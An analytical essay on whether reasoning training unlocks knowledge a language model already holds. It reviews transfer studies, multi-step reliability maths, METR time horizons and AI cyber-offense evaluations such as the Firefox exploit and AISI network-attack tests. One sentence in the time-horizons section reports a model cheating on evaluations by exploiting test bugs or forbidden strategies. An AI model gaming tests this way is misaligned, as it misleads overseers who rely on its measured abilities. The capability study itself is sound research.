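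After 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also caution that the result doesn't show that training created new lines of reasoning, because the combination draws on two models.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on easier problems. It examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve each of them within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught it to lay out its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

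Developers can push past the base model's limits with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds the hardest problems a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond that limit, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose. The teacher's guidance probably explains some of the improvement, given what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

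Better reasoning can unlock specialist knowledge only if practice on one kind of problem brings out ability in another. The practice doesn't have to create a new ability, since making an existing one reliable is enough.

### Specialists close to the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how much of this ability is already present by replacing training with random guesses. They added a small random change to all of a pretrained model's weights, tested the new version, and repeated this many times. Their measure, solution density, is the chance that such a change improves the score by at least some margin m:

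δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, ε for the random change and s for the score on a task. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density of helpful changes rose steadily with size, from a level where they are very rare in small models to one where they are common in large models.

The team then turned this into a training method. They made up to 5,000 random versions of a model, kept the 50 that did best on some practice problems, and combined their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation. The comparison favoured the new method because each model trained by reinforcement learning gave only one answer. Voting also improved those models' results.

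Random noise contains no mathematics, and the practice problems only determine which versions are kept. Choosing 50 out of 5,000 conveys about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach a model maths, so the ability must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

Much of the improvement was superficial, though. On a set of school maths problems, 19.0% of the answers became correct only because they were now in the right format, and another 12.3% because the models fixed a wrong answer. The gains also levelled off with larger models and more guesses, so this method may not give a model skills far from what it can already do.

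Gan and Isola also tested 500 of the random changes on maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. The changes that helped most with one task often made the model worse at others. A small change may make a large model better at chemistry, but it isn't the same change that makes it better at maths, and finding it takes chemistry problems. That looks more like targeted training that draws on stored knowledge than better general reasoning that unlocks it.

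The specialists may also be harder to find than their number suggests. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař searched for them among a much smaller set of possible changes and got mixed results.

### Learning to combine skills

Random changes to the weights may miss the improvements that matter most here, which are general skills such as planning or combining facts. Such a skill could take many training steps to learn and then help in every field.

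In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a skill using an artificial task in which each basic skill is a function that turns one string of characters into another. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, then f("cat") is "tac" and g(f("cat")) is "tacc". To get this right, a model needs to know both functions and how to feed the result of one into the other.

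The model first learned the separate functions through ordinary next-token training. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that combined functions. The model learned to handle combinations it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data didn't teach it to do this. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't either, and the resulting model was excellent at those functions but unable to combine them.

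A model that had practised combining string functions could also combine the basic skills of a different task, even though it had never practised combining those skills. This worked only if it had already learned them.

This closely matches the unlocking account, in which the basic skills are pieces of security knowledge from pretraining and the model learns to combine them by practising on maths and code. However, the string functions were few and the model had learned them properly, whereas a model's knowledge of browser flaws is likely to be patchy.

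Yuan and colleagues also argue that the evidence from high values of k is misleading. They think base models catch up only on tasks they could already do reasonably well, so tests on those tasks can't reveal a new skill.

Practising skills separately wasn't enough in other experiments either. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at individual maths skills through reinforcement learning but usually failed at problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but not the reverse.

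Training on combined problems also works with ordinary maths problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second problem. After this training, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on single problems. A model with 30 billion weights solved 78%, compared with 58%.

It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills from reinforcement learning alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the model had first seen worked examples of combined problems, and notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that its practice problems had three to five parts, so a model that had never combined skills may have solved too few to earn any rewards.

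### Which fields benefit from training elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues tested transfer between real fields. Their collection, Guru, has 92,000 practice problems with checkable answers in maths, programming, science, logic, simulation (mostly predicting what code will do without running it) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each field, trained two Qwen models separately on each field, and tested each trained model on all six.

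Models improved at maths, programming and science even when they practised on another field. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they practised on those fields. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three fields thoroughly, so any reasoning practice could draw out what the models knew. The unlocking account predicts this pattern, but Cheng and colleagues inferred how well pretraining had covered each field rather than measuring it.

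Within maths and programming, practice in other fields helped much more with easy tests than with hard ones, and it made almost no difference on the hardest. The implications for software security are mixed. Pretraining data probably contains a great deal about security, which makes transfer more likely, but writing a working exploit is among the hardest programming tasks, which makes it less likely.

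Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. In one experiment, a model trained on difficult maths problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than one trained on a mixture, but 9.2 points lower on a set of simple programming problems.

Three earlier models trained mostly on maths or science scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, while the smaller Guru model scored 39%. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning. The test gives partial credit, so scores near zero suggest the earlier models often failed to answer in the required form.

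Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled their models' pretraining data to measure how much exposure to a subject is enough. They presented the same kind of arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems of every length in the first setting but only the simplest ones in the second. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally.

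The models did not learn to solve the second setting's longer problems when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but at 1% they learned to solve even problems of 20 operations. They needed only a small amount of basic knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on.

That is encouraging for the unlocking account, but half of the practice problems came from the second setting. In that respect the experiment resembles targeted training on a little-known field, and it doesn't show that practice in one setting is enough for the other. The 1% threshold is also hard to apply to large models, because it's unclear whether the amount of text or its share of the training data matters. In this experiment 1% was about 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of a pretraining run of 10 trillion. A great many specialisms would reach 100 million tokens, but very few would make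 up 1% of the data.

### When maths training doesn't help

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at maths. They divided each model's relative gain in other fields by its relative gain in maths, and found that most of the models did not carry their improvement over. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than those fine-tuned on worked solutions.

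Those models differed in many ways, so the team ran a controlled test. They took one Qwen model with 14 billion weights and trained it only on maths problems. One copy learned from a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning. These are their scores, in percent:

| Test | Before | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
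| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Two copies of a model, one trained on worked maths solutions and the other with reinforcement learning, did about equally well at competition maths, but the copy trained on worked solutions became worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states and word choices much less, which may be why it harmed other skills less. When a maths-trained model does badly in other fields, the cause may therefore be the training method rather than a failure of reasoning to transfer.

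With reinforcement learning, maths practice alone raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11. This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning can carry over to fields that the training left out. The jump in planning looks even more impressive, but a starting score of 10.7% suggests that the model may often have failed to answer in the right format. (The paper gives the model an average of 60.0 across the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, but the individual scores average about 51.)

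The medical score rose by less than 3 points, probably because medical exams depend more on recalling facts, and practising maths doesn't teach a model to find medical facts. By contrast, the models that improved in the experiments on recall had practised on factual questions.

In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), a model that had learned to reason mostly about maths and code had no head start in medicine. The study gave the same medical training to two related models with 7 billion weights, a plain Qwen model and one that had learned to reason from traces written by DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning on medical examples, the plain model averaged 52.8% on five medical tests, while the other averaged 38.1%. Adding reinforcement learning on medical questions raised the plain model to 60.0% but lowered the other to 31.5%.

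To find out why, the study used GPT-4o to split each reasoning trace into steps and check the facts in them against medical textbooks. It also measured how much each step reduced uncertainty about the right answer. The two fine-tuned models reasoned about equally well by the second measure, but the plain model got 63% of its facts right, compared with 56% for the other.

In this case, better reasoning in maths did not make up for weaker medical knowledge. The study suggests that training on maths and code may have interfered with what the second model could learn about medicine. But that model had learned to reason by copying traces, the method that transferred badly in Huan and colleagues' study. A fairer test of whether better reasoning unlocks existing knowledge would start with a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

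### General models against specialists

Older models trained specifically for medicine or law now do worse than general models. On a test of Chinese labour law, the best earlier legal model scored 0.29 and the best general model scored 0.61, according to *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026). *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than general ones on clinical text, partly because their base models were outdated.

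Specialists built on recent models are more competitive. A new model trained for Chinese labour law scored 0.68 on the same test. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a legal model with only 8 billion weights that scored 0.689 on legal knowledge, compared with 0.644 for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-weight model performed about as well as far larger general models. In all three cases, the specialist's developers also ran the comparison, so they may have favoured tests that suited it.

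In medicine, a better comparison is between a specialist model and the general model it started from. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six medical models this way and found gains on most of its datasets. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that medical training helped, for example by raising the score of MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma, by about 17% in relative terms. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no extra medical training, had the highest average in that study.

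But specialist training doesn't always help. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds that they couldn't have seen before. Neither version of MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3, and ChatGPT (72.5%) and Claude (62.1%) both outscored the medical models. On written medical questions, by contrast, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that MedGemma 27B beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

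*MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models could draw the overall conclusion from a group of medical studies. When the models had to rely on stored knowledge, automated judges rated conclusions from MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma, higher than Gemma's. When the prompt included the relevant material, the ratings did not differ significantly. The medical training therefore seems to have improved what the model knew or could recall, but not its ability to reason about evidence it was given.

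These comparisons suggest that a few years of general progress can outweigh specialist training, although specialist training often still helps a current model. They don't show that better reasoning caused the general progress. A newer general model usually has more weights and more recent training data, including medical and legal text, so it may know more about medicine or law than an older specialist.

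### One factor behind most scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, which also seems to favour the unlocking account. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a single capability score, built from 39 benchmarks, that predicts a model's results on the individual benchmarks well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

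Other researchers have found much the same using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares this pattern to the "g factor" in psychology, the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

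The number of factors depends partly on the models and tests used. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning). A later study by Ilić and Gignac, on many more models, found one factor that explained about 66% of the variation.

The general factor does not prove that a general reasoning ability improves every field at once, because the same pattern can appear without any transfer between fields. Suppose a company releases three models in a row, and trains each one harder than the last on both maths and law. The maths scores are 40, 60 and 80, and the law scores are 30, 50 and 70. The correlation is perfect, even if practice in one subject did nothing for the other.

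AI companies generally add more data and computing power with each generation of models. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmark scores look stronger when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing only models released at about the same time would reduce this problem, but a company with more money can still train its models harder in every field than its rivals can.

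To distinguish transfer from the effects of broad training, researchers have to change a model's training in one field and test it in the others. Cheng et al. and Huan et al. did this, but only with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

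## How reliability over many steps makes a skill appear suddenly

Most tests of whether reasoning carries over between fields require a single answer. Specialist work such as exploiting a security flaw takes many steps, so a modest improvement in reasoning can greatly increase the chance of completing it.

Suppose a job has n steps and the model must get all of them right. Let p be the chance that it gets any one step right, and K the chance that it holds the necessary knowledge and recalls it. Then

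success = K × pⁿ

If a job has 50 steps and K is 0.8, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes the job about 0.4% of the time. At 97% it finishes about 17% of the time, and at 99% about 48%. K is the same in all three cases; the model finishes more jobs because its mistakes fall from one in ten steps to one in a hundred. Someone who saw only the finished jobs might think the model had just learned the trade.

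| Chance of getting each step right (p) | 5 steps, K = 0.8 | 50 steps, K = 0.8 | 50 steps, K = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 47% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.97 | 69% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 76% | 48% | 3.0% |
| 0.999 | 80% | 76% | 4.8% |

The same improvement looks gradual on a job with only five steps, so short tests give little warning of sudden gains on long ones. A jump like the one from two working Firefox exploits to 181 can therefore happen without a sudden change inside the model.

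In the last column, the model usually lacks the knowledge. With K at 0.05, it would finish only 5% of the jobs even if it never made a mistake. Similarly, a careful mechanic who has never heard of a failing ignition coil may still fail to fix the stalling car.

The unlocking account requires that K was already high in the older model and that general training raised p. But the formula gives the same result whatever raised p, and practice on the field's own tasks could also raise it. A sudden jump on a long task therefore shows only that a model can improve suddenly without learning new facts. It doesn't favour the unlocking account over targeted training.

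Testers can estimate K and p separately by giving a model similar jobs of different lengths. If the formula holds, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as the number of steps grows. The slope gives p, and extending the line back to zero steps gives K.

### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

The formula makes two assumptions that don't hold for real agents: that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins the job.

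Agents can complete long tasks more often by repairing their mistakes, which is probably much of what people call autonomy. Suppose an agent gets one step in ten wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only one step in a hundred stays wrong, so the agent finishes a 50-step job about 61% of the time instead of 0.5%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Kwa, West and colleagues read transcripts of agents at work for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat actions that had failed.

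Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that only required models to carry out a given plan. Each model received a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99, so it needed no stored knowledge. It didn't need to plan either, because the prompt gave it a word at each turn, and it only had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

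All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required the same knowledge of every model.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but they too got worse when it did. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

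The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote a reasoning trace before each answer. They did about as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They may have learned from their reasoning training to produce the right answer rather than continue a pattern. Or the earlier turns may not have affected them, because the traces from those turns were no longer in the prompt.

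The team also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps without writing anything down first, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Some of that gap comes from writing down the intermediate totals. Among commercial models that could think first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

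So reliability can improve greatly while the necessary knowledge stays the same. But adding up numbers is much simpler than a real job. It has only one right method, and a model gets no credit for correcting itself later. Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

The same step can also be harder in a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small Qwen model chains of either 24 or 48 simple arithmetic steps, with the first 24 identical in both. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A follow-up experiment suggested that the main cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that agents' risk of failure rises as a task goes on. If p comes from short tasks, the formula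 will therefore tend to overestimate success on long ones, unless the agent is good at repairing its mistakes.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Steps are hard to define in realistic tasks, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

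In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had so few tasks of that length that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

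In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

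The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handles uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies.

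Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. According to METR (2026), they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models see poorly. Better planning can't make up for poor vision.

When METR introduced the measure, it thought the problem was mainly p rather than K. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents seem to struggle more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

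In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested an even simpler reading of METR's data, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This is the K × pⁿ model with K set to 1 and minutes in place of steps.

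The half-life model also predicts horizons at other levels of reliability. For a success rate q,

horizon at q = (50% horizon) × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

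Ord offered the half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, as a rough description, and noted that human success rates fell more slowly than they would under a constant risk. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length they complete 50% of the time. Under the half-life model, it would be about three times shorter. By 2026 Ord had dropped the constant-risk assumption and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

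Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent with a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same half-life, a 47% success rate at one hour would imply only 22% at two hours. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though its risk of failure is constant within every task.

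Missing knowledge would have a similar effect, since a model that lacks a crucial fact fails however short the task is. METR's results for GPT-5 are tentative evidence of this. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on only one task in 64.

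Much of the outcome therefore depends on the task itself. GPT-5 may have failed some tasks because it lacked knowledge they needed, or because they contained a step that was too hard for it. Rerunning the failed tasks with the relevant facts supplied would help to show which.

### Emergence and all-or-nothing scoring

The same arithmetic underlies an older debate about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities found in larger models but not in smaller ones. On tasks such as adding long numbers, models scored close to zero or no better than chance up to a certain size, and then scores rose steeply.

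A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. An exact-match test gives no credit for a five-digit answer unless all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it scores p⁵, which can rise steeply while p rises smoothly. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became gradual improvements.

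Scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models stayed at chance level until their errors at predicting text fell below a threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

Even when all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump, the change can be real for people who use the model. Four correct digits out of five may deserve partial credit on a maths test, but a car repair with 49 correct steps out of 50 may leave the car unusable, and an exploit that almost works is useless to an attacker. For repairs and exploits, all-or-nothing scoring measures what people care about. A score for partial progress is also useful because it would show the improvement building up before the jump.

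Some changes may be abrupt even within a single step. The Qwen3 models stopped copying their earlier errors once they could think before answering, a change in behaviour that multiplying success rates doesn't explain. Testers can check for such changes by comparing how often the old and new models get each step right. If that rate rose only a little, multiplying it over many steps explains the jump. If it rose sharply, the newer model has probably gained an ability, such as noticing its own mistakes.

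### Seeing a skill before it appears

If a skill builds up gradually while the score stays at zero, testers might be able to detect it early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could use models that did no better than chance on a task to predict when larger models would succeed. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They then fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning.

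They tried this on four standard tests where large models' scores had already jumped, including one of school maths and one of general knowledge. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the skill.

This would be a useful warning, but harder to get for long specialist jobs. The four tests consist of short questions, and few fields have thousands of worked examples of a 50-step job. The method also predicts the effects of scaling up pretraining, whereas the unlocking account is mostly about what later training adds.

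Success after fine-tuning also would not prove that a weak model already held the knowledge, because fine-tuning on a field's questions may teach it new facts. Testers could reduce this problem by fine-tuning on only a few examples and checking that none contain the facts needed for the test.

The K × pⁿ model suggests another approach: break a job into stages and start the language model at each one with all the earlier work done correctly. If a language model completes the first stage 60% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%, it will finish the whole job only 3% of the time. If the next model improves only the third stage, to 80%, the overall rate rises to 24%. Testers could have seen in advance that the weak third stage was holding the skill back. Zhao's results suggest that such estimates will be somewhat too high, because models tend to do worse on the same steps in a longer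 task.

### When progress sped up

Each laboratory's progress seems to have sped up around the time it began large-scale reasoning training, as one would expect if reasoning made existing knowledge usable in many fields at once. METR's January estimates show a similar change, with horizons doubling every 196 days over the long run but every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026).

The timing is only weak evidence. The faster trend begins in 2023, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the size of the speed-up depends partly on the choice of tasks.

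The scale may also exaggerate the speed-up. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through that range between early 2023 and early 2025, which is also when reasoning training arrived.

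Laboratories were also changing other things at the time, including their data, their tools for agents and how much they trained models to write software. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so we would expect the same speed-up from targeted training.

A better test is whether progress also sped up on work that is hard to practise because no program can score it. So far, models do worse on such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, the time horizon estimated from METR's trend is 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work. This is Naam's own comparison, and real work is messier than METR's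 tasks in many ways.

Targeted training easily explains this gap. Judgment-heavy work also gives an agent less feedback, so it has fewer chances to notice and fix its mistakes, and p would be lower there even if general reasoning had improved everywhere. Models are getting better at judgment-heavy work too. On METR's evaluation-design tasks, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

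## The evidence from cybersecurity

Because security is so easy to practise, most improvements in it could come either from unlocked knowledge or from training on similar tasks.

### The Firefox test

Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts in Anthropic's April 2026 Firefox comparison. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

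Anthropic later turned this into a formal test of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes came from those attempts, the success rate was 72%. The target imitated one part of Firefox without several of the browser's normal defences, so this isn't a success rate against the real browser.

Almost all of the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's summary of the system card's charts. Mythos Preview could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

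For that one flaw, Opus 4.6 evidently had the knowledge it needed, and the newer model was far more reliable. The unlocking account predicts this, but so does the targeted-training account, since practice at writing exploits would also improve reliability. For the other three flaws, the test doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

Anthropic also ran its models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. It graded the worst crash in each run from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade 1 or 2 about 250 to 275 times and grade 3 once. Mythos Preview reached grade 1 or 2 595 times and grade 5 on ten targets.

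It caused slightly more than twice as many minor crashes, but its results at the highest severity level rose from zero to ten. Small gains in reliability, multiplied over many steps, would produce this pattern whatever kind of training they came from.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that all the models could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards an exploit. The older models could do the early part of the job but not the later part, which fits the unlocking account. The support is weak, though, because the test describes each flaw to the model, and triggering it may take little knowledge of how to write an exploit.

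### Flaws that nobody had reported

When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. It can't have done that with flaws that nobody had reported.

A model could still have learned to find new flaws by training on thousands of old ones of the same kinds. The discoveries are therefore evidence against memorisation, but they don't help to determine whether better reasoning unlocked knowledge the model already held or targeted training taught it the skill.

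The new flaws seem to be of familiar kinds. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher but saw no new classes of flaw, according to Epoch AI. Carlini and colleagues credit language models in general with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", although they attribute the leap to Mythos Preview to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. This supports the premise that models use stored knowledge to find flaws, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had stored as much as Mythos Preview.

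### AISI's tests and the token budget

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps, and never finished. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

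Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead. This suggests that the lead didn't come from more search alone.

Token budgets still have a large effect on scores. Among AISI's shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest on every attempt with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The weights were the same in both cases, so missing knowledge did not cause the lower score.

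But a bigger budget only helps a model that can use it well. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from bigger budgets. An older model may repeat failed actions for most of a long run. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from more search and how much from better autonomy.

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested are more informative. The newer one completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the older one and GPT-5.5 each completed it in three. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, and even a real difference needn't reflect a large change in the model. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to 98% would be enough to raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

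Only the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI says the older checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, so a lack of knowledge about industrial equipment wasn't what stopped it there.

Two checkpoints of one model probably share most or all of their pretraining. If these two do, new pretraining text and a larger model can't explain the improvement. Later training must then have either helped the model use what it already knew (the unlocking account) or taught it more about attacking networks (the targeted-training account).

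### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The two models had looked equal in some earlier comparisons, but newer, harder tests showed a difference between them. Epoch AI found that some of the earlier testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were close to the maximum score on several benchmarks.

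Mythos Preview's general ability jumped along with its security ability. On Anthropic's own index of general ability, progress leading up to the model was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in trend. This makes general improvement a more plausible cause of the security gains. A jump in security alone would suggest security training, which is roughly Millidge's argument. The security and general indexes use different tests and units, so comparing them can't show whether security improved more than everything else.

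Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because no public benchmark for it still had room for improvement. It instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. Anthropic alone had committed up to $100 million in credits for companies and projects that wanted to check their software.

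More searching could therefore explain much of the surge. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that AI had already been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years".

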